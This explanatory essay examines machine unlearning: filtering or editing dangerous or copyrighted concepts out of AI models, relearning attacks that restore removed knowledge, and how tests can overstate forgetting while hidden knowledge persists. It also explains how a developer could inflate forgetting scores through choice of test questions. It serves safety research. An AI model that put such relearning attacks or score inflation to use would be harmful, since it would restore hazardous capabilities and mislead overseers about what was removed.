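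Roland and colleagues used a small attack, about half a million tokens, to test whether forgotten subjects would return. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also accepts that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

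### What a model learns anyway

Chess gives an example of such an ability. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on games in which nobody was ever in check, then showed them positions with a check. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training. The models trained without checks had still learned how the pieces move and what good moves look like, which is most of what a player needs to answer a check.

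The models still hadn't fully learned to respond to check. A related model, which was given games with checks but never trained on the replies, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. However, chess models of this kind could learn the rest with less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3% to 7.5% counting some preparatory training. When Marosi and Antal scrambled the rule so that the "correct" replies were arbitrary moves, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data as for the real rule. The real rule therefore took less data because of what the models had already learned from ordinary chess. A 7-billion-parameter model relearned the programming language Rust in a similar way.

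This limits what any training-time boundary can do for a skill that a model can assemble from harmless parts. It also makes the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* look less decisive. Marosi and Antal cite Rathi and Radford (2026), who filtered a medical subject out of smaller models and could restore it with less than 0.2% as much text as the original training used. That share fell as the models grew. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in training. An attack with more text might have succeeded, if the attacker could find enough of it.

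### Who labels the medical article

All these methods need examples labelled as inside or outside the target, and a program often does the labelling. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's classifier, which scores each article on 64 topics, and kept only the topic with the highest score. An article on antibiotic resistance that scored 0.48 for medicine and 0.46 for biology would count as medicine, so the weak filter would keep it and the strict filter would remove it. If the two scores were swapped, both filters would remove it.

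With SGTM, the same article would usually go into the unlabelled group, where absorption could sort its contents between the biology weights and the ordinary ones. That seems a sensible way to treat borderline cases, because the developer doesn't have to classify each one as biology or not. But Shilov and colleagues filled the group with a random 90% of everything outside biology, not just the doubtful articles, and treated the other 10% as definitely not biology. The article on antibiotic resistance would therefore have a one in ten chance of training the ordinary weights with the biology weights switched off, and the ordinary weights would then learn whatever biology it contained, which the developer wanted to prevent.

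The other studies set their boundaries in equally practical ways. Cloud and colleagues removed the concept of forests from a model trained on children's stories by targeting any story with the words "forest", "tree" or "woodland". This rule would include a story about a Christmas tree and could miss one about a jungle. GRAM's virology data came from a database of biomedical papers, while the core learned from educational web pages, some of which presumably explain viruses. Switching off the virology module removes what the model learned from the papers, which may be the right boundary for a weapons risk but isn't what most people mean by virology.

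A stricter threshold catches more of the target but also more unrelated documents. In the final phase of training, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut the share removed to 5.0%. Almost half of the flagged documents were therefore removed under one version of the filter and kept under the other. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier found 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At those rates, removing 98 hazardous documents also removes about 125 harmless ones.

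The developer has to decide where the boundary lies before training, when nobody can yet see what the model will lose. Eldan and Russinovich could have changed their list of Harry Potter terms and run the unlearning again with little compute. If a developer decides after training that vaccine papers should have stayed in the core, they can switch the whole virology module back on, but they would have to train the model again to move only the vaccine papers.

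## Checking a claim that a concept is gone

A developer who filters the training data can list the documents the model never saw, but one who edits a finished model has to test whether the edit worked. That requires a standard of success, and a concept doesn't come with one the way a list of records does.

### The standard for deleting records

When the target is a list of records, the standard is a reference model trained without them, like those Zhu and colleagues used. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard". An edited model succeeds if nobody can tell it apart from the reference model.

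Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this more exactly. Training involves chance, so two retraining runs give slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between ranges of possible models. Let $\Theta'$ be the edited model and $\Theta_R$ a model retrained on everything except the forget set. One common version of the standard requires, for every set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

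where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0, and the outcome is that the model correctly names somebody's home town. If retrained models do this 10% of the time, the edited model may do it at most 11.1% of the time and must do it at least 9.0% of the time. A model that always refuses to answer fails, because it is right too rarely.

Many tests ignore that lower limit and treat any fall in accuracy on the forget set as progress. *AI Engram* (2026) describes a score that doesn't:

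$$\frac{|E_{\text{edited}} - E_{\text{reference}}|}{|E_{\text{original}} - E_{\text{reference}}|}$$

Here $E$ is the share of tokens in a model's answers that exactly match the correct ones, and the best score is 0. Suppose the original model matches 80% of the tokens, and the reference model, which never saw the records, matches 30% because parts of many answers are easy to guess. An edited model that matches 32% scores 0.04. One that matches nothing scores 0.6, because its behavior is much further from the reference model's.

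A reference model also shows whether the edited model should keep abilities it gained from the records. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems, without permission, and later has to remove them. The edited model might refuse those problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. It should keep that skill if the reference model learned it from other data, and lose it if the reference model lacks it.

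Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as the last version saved before the records came in, or a smaller model retrained without them, as long as the developer explains what the substitute fails to capture. That seems reasonable for facts, but a small model is a poor substitute when the question is about reasoning, because a larger one might infer what the small one can't.

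Matching the reference model doesn't always give the requester what they wanted, even when the request is to remove records. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a company leaves a person's data out of training. A user then gives the model some public details about that person, and the model infers something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people. The person may still feel wronged, even though the company has removed the records completely.

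### What a concept's reference model depends on

Training a reference model for a concept requires deciding which training data contain the concept. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes concept-level requests as not wanting the model to generate content "related to" something, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as related. Yoon and colleagues note that a request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Each reading removes different documents and so gives a different reference model. A model trained without his biography can still summarise *Carrie*, but one trained without any page that mentions him probably can't.

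*Deep Ignorance* gives an example of this with real data. It used two filters, and in the final phase of training one removed nearly twice as many documents as the other. A model trained with either filter could reasonably serve as the reference for a model that doesn't know dangerous biology, and an edited model might match one but not the other.

A filter can also exclude part of a document and keep the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens can shape a model's capabilities even when the labels are imperfect. Such labels can be good enough for making a model worse at something, but a reference model needs better ones, because any labeling error becomes an error in the standard.

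According to Bogen and colleagues, the training data for the image generator CommonCanvas contain no in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, and the character appears only in people's personal photographs. CommonCanvas can still draw him when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". If the target is the copyrighted pictures, CommonCanvas is a suitable reference model, and an edited generator should be able to draw Mickey about as well as it does. If the target is the character, CommonCanvas is not a suitable reference, because it learned from photographs that the developer should also have removed.

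Benchmarks differ in whether they include a retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues report that TOFU, a test built on fictitious authors, compares each edited model with a retrained one, although several later studies using TOFU left that comparison out. MUSE uses a retrained model to check for privacy leaks but treats lower memorisation scores as better. RWKU, which covers real people and facts, has no retrained model. Neither does WMDP, which doesn't correspond to any defined part of the training data.

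Yoon and colleagues conclude that developers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of records, and describe other kinds of forgetting with words such as "suppression" or "editing". They would also accept the broad term with a qualifier, if the qualifier determines what counts as evidence. They are right that researchers shouldn't promise deletion and then show only that a model stopped answering. But records and concepts differ less sharply than their vocabulary suggests, because once a developer has assigned documents to a concept, the concept can also have a reference model, one never trained on those documents. Anthropic assesses GRAM by comparing a model whose virology module has been removed with one never trained on the virology data, though this comparison can't show whether the developer chose the right data.

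### One edit, three scores

The choice of boundary affects the score even when nobody trains a reference model. Suppose a developer edits a model to forget a topic and then tests it on 1,000 items. Judges agree that 800 of these belong to the topic and disagree about the other 200. If the model has forgotten 760 of the clear items and 80 of the borderline ones, its score is 95% when the borderline items are excluded and 84% when they are included.

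The same model gets different results depending on how the developer treats the borderline cases. If the developer leaves them out, the model has forgotten 95% of the target. If they count as part of the target, it has forgotten 84% (840 of 1,000 items). If they count as material to keep, it has still forgotten 95% of the target, but it has also lost 40% of the closest material outside it, which most people would call serious collateral damage.

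The choice can also change which edit looks better. The table adds a second invented edit, B, which forgets 90% of the clear members and 80% of the borderline cases.

| Treatment of the 200 borderline cases | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 95% forgotten | 90% forgotten |
| Counted as target | 84% forgotten | 88% forgotten |
| Counted as target at half weight | 88.9% forgotten | 88.9% forgotten |
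| Counted as material to keep | 95% forgotten, 40% damage | 90% forgotten, 80% damage |

B is better only if borderline cases fully belong to the target. Someone who thinks membership comes in degrees might naturally give those cases half weight, which produces a tie here.

The share of borderline cases in the test also affects the score. If the developer had written 50 questions about them instead of 200, and the model had forgotten 40% of those, edit A would have scored 91.8% with borderline cases counted as target. A developer could raise the score deliberately by writing easier questions, or by accident, since questions about clear members are much easier to write.

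### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers none of 300 open questions about the target correctly. The developer can say, with 95% confidence, that the model would answer fewer than about 1% of such questions correctly, but not that the knowledge is gone. If the model's true rate of correct answers were $p$, the chance of no correct answers to 300 independent questions would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is above about 1%.

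"Such questions" means questions drawn in the same way as the 300. If all 300 were about clear members of the concept, the result gives no bound for borderline cases. Suppose one in five user questions is about a borderline case, and the model still answers 60% of those. It then answers at least 12% of user questions, despite its perfect test result.

The questions also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of each of 30 questions and reports a clean result on all 300. If the wording doesn't affect whether the model knows the answer, the test has checked only 30 facts, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. The bound also fails if the developer tried many settings for the edit and kept the one that did best on those same questions.

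Even a true rate of 1% may be too high, since a million user questions could then produce 10,000 answers that reveal the concept. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 test questions with no such answers. An occasional lapse probably does little harm if the concept is a painter's style, but one answer may be enough to do harm if it is a step in making a weapon. Someone who wants that answer will also choose questions deliberately rather than at random.

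### Two failures that look alike

Suppose a developer announces that a model has forgotten the Titanic, and a user then gets it to talk about the ship. The test may have covered too little of the concept. The developer might have asked only about the sinking, while the user asked about the ship's construction. Or the knowledge may still be in the model, and the edit only stopped the model from revealing it when asked in the way the developer did. The test score and the user's success don't show which explanation is right.

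An evaluator can tell them apart by changing either the facts or the way of asking while keeping the other the same. The table uses invented figures to show the share of correct answers one might see.

| What went wrong | Tested facts, asked as before | New facts, asked as before | Tested facts, asked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test covered too little | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| The edit hid the knowledge | 2% | 2% | 40% |
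| Both | 2% | 40% | 40% |

The developer needs to know whether the test covered too little or the edit only hid the knowledge, because the repairs are different. In the first case, the developer has to decide whether the new facts belong to the target before adding them to the forget set. In the second, a more exact definition of the Titanic won't help, and the developer needs another method. Rinberg and colleagues' ripple curves don't show which of the two happened.

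When an edited model correctly answers questions asked differently, it may be working the answers out from facts it was supposed to keep, rather than using hidden knowledge of the concept. Comparing it with a reference model that never learned the concept can help distinguish the two. Suppose the edited model gets 40% of the answers right. If the reference model also gets 40%, the edited model is probably reasoning from what remains. If the reference model gets 5%, the edited model probably still has the knowledge.

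Two groups have reported in general terms that models often keep knowledge they seem to have forgotten. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that models could regain most of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Microsoft's researchers similarly report in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) that models can appear to forget on standard tests without being resistant to recovery of the knowledge.

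### Letters and probabilities

Researchers at Anthropic tested directly for hidden knowledge in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap based their conclusion on publicly released models that other teams had edited to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The figures are in an account of the study on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

The cybersecurity test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The usual format gives the model four answers labelled A to D, and it picks a letter. Some of the edited models scored little better than chance, so by the normal standard the unlearning had worked.

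Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. Suppose a model used to pick the correct letter with 90% confidence and now gives each letter about 25%, as if it were guessing. It might still give the text of the correct answer a probability of 0.006, and the three wrong answers 0.001, 0.0008 and 0.0002. (These numbers are small because many sentences could follow a question.) The correct answer then has three quarters of the total, so the model still rates it as much more likely than the others.

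Of the 23 edited models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Failing to cover enough of the topic can't explain this result, because the questions were the same and only the way of reading the model's response changed. The letter format also tests whether a model can match an answer to its label, and an edit can break that ability without affecting what the model knows about computer security.

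"Most" could mean 55% of those questions or 95%. The correct answers may also sound more plausible than the others, in which case even a model that had never read about hacking would rank them first more than a quarter of the time. 凤凰网 doesn't report a comparison with such a model, so it is hard to say how much of the preference comes from knowledge. The result also doesn't show that the other nine models lost the knowledge, since a model can fail two tests and pass a third. Still, a score near 25% on the letter format is weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything.

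The study also looked at how the edits lowered the scores. In some models, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles the later computation, and the methods with the most impressive test scores appear to work this way. In others, including those edited with gradient ascent, the answer seems to form partway through the layers and then get outweighed near the end. Both effects are products of training, so neither involves the model pretending.

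If a disturbance causes the apparent forgetting, the model will seem to have forgotten only what triggers that disturbance. The developer may have defined the target carefully with a forget set and a retain set, but in use the disturbance depends on whether the model treats a particular text as similar to the forget set. The range of texts that trigger it could therefore be quite different from the one the developer intended.

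### Looking inside the model

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends checking whether the edited model's internal representations resemble those of a retrained model, and whether any remaining difference is random or has a pattern. Output tests are useful for judging what users can get from a model, but on their own they can overestimate how much it has forgotten.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used, to measure how close the target knowledge is to reaching the model's output. In most of the unlearned models, it was considerably closer than in a model trained only on the retained data. Some of these unlearned models had passed the standard tests. The title's advice is sensible because training a model to score well on an internal measure may only keep that measure from detecting the knowledge, without removing it.

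Internal checks can also give conflicting results. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compared five methods on TOFU. Gradient ascent did well on the benchmark's usual measure, but Llama's representations still held 0.41 bits of information, out of a maximum of one, about whether a text was in the forget set. RMU left much less. But Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that CUT, the earlier version of RMU, left a good deal of cybersecurity knowledge in place.

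Both findings can be true, because knowing whether a text was in the forget set is different from knowing the answer to a question about hacking. Someone who asked a company to delete their records may care a great deal about the first, while a developer worried about cyberattacks cares about the second. An internal check therefore has to test for the information that the claim is about. It also has to be strong enough, since a small neural network can recover an attribute from a representation even when no linear probe can.

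### What a checkable claim would state

The claim "The generator has forgotten Kelly McKernan's style" is too vague to test. A testable version would state at least five things. The table gives an invented example.

| Part of the claim | What it might state |
|---|---|
| Membership rule | A picture is in the style if at least four of five trained judges, shown 20 of McKernan's paintings, think the same artist could have made it |
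| Borderline cases | Pictures that two or three judges accept count as neither target nor material to keep, and the developer reports them separately |
| Distance range | The test covers the 20 painters closest to McKernan in style and 50 chosen at random |
| Ways of asking | Prompts use the artist's name, descriptions without the name, several languages and sample images |
| Permitted damage | No neighbouring painter's recognition rate falls by more than five percentage points |

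The developer would then report a result, such as 4 pictures in the style out of 1,000, along with how they drew the prompts.

The membership rule has to work on new cases, because users will produce pictures that aren't in any test. A list of 100 paintings isn't enough, and neither is the name of a classifier that nobody else can run. For a dual-use concept, the rule also has to account for purpose, as ConceptGuard's pairs of harmful and benign texts do.

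The number of judges affects how many cases are borderline. If judges work independently and are as consistent as the people who checked Moayeri and colleagues' tags, three will all agree on about half of the items, but five will all agree on only about a third. A developer who requires unanimity could create more borderline cases by hiring more judges, and then leave those cases out of the score. The rule and the number of judges should be fixed before anyone looks at the model's results, because the same answers produced both the 95% and the 84% in the earlier example.

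The distance range matters because damage fades gradually, as the ripple curves showed. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found the same pattern with three methods on two model families. The damage also varied a lot between forget sets, even with the same method settings, so a developer can't assume that collateral damage measured for one target will be similar for another.

*PreUnlearn* also tried to predict the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. The most useful predictors compared the forget set with the test material, for example on similarity in meaning, length and vocabulary. The predictions ranked cases well enough for a developer to see which subjects needed the closest checks. This makes it more practical to agree on a limit for the damage in advance, when a developer has less reason to set it at whatever the edit caused.

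The invented claim limits the damage to each neighbouring painter, rather than the average damage, because a small average can include a large loss for one painter. If 70 painters lose one percentage point on average, each may have lost one point, or one of them, perhaps McKernan's closest imitator, may have lost 70 and the others none.

The tests should match the access people will have to the model. If users can reach it only through a company's website, hiding the knowledge may be enough, and Yoon and colleagues agree that applications often need only to keep a model from disclosing something. If the company releases the weights, people can change the model as well as question it, so the claim has to cover changed versions too. In that case, a developer who has only tested prompts should say so and avoid the word "removed".

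Outsiders also need a way to check that the model has forgotten. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement from how much the model forgot, how much it kept and whether its responses reveal what was in the forget set. These requirements can conflict. The easiest way to prove that a model has forgotten one person's records might be to show that it behaves unusually when someone asks about them. But a stranger can also infer from that behaviour that the person asked for deletion, which the person may have wanted to keep private.

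### Whether this certifies anything real

A critic could object that all this shows only that the model has forgotten the concept as the developer defined it. The developer writes a rule, tests the model against it and announces success, but nobody has shown that the rule describes Kelly McKernan's style. A company could define "virology" as whatever its 300 questions cover. Its report that the model has forgotten virology would then be true, even if the model could still answer other virology questions.

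The objection is correct about what the test shows, but stipulated standards can still be useful. Food labelled gluten-free in the European Union can contain up to 20 parts per million of gluten. This limit is stipulated, but people with coeliac disease can rely on the label because the limit is public, laboratories can measure it, and there is medical evidence that most patients tolerate that amount. A claim about forgetting can also be public and measurable.

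The developer would also need evidence that the rule is a good one, and could collect some of it. They could apply the rule to 500 new pictures and separately ask McKernan which ones are in the style. If the results match McKernan's answers on 480 pictures, the stipulated style is close to the one McKernan had in mind, but if they match on only 350, the developer has certified something else under the same name. For dangerous biology, specialists who hadn't helped write the rule could classify new documents for the same comparison.

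This check works only where the people consulted agree. If half the specialists think a paper on virus transmission belongs to the target and half don't, no rule can match them all, and more testing won't settle who is right. Whoever makes the claim can still report how many such cases there were and what the model now does with them.
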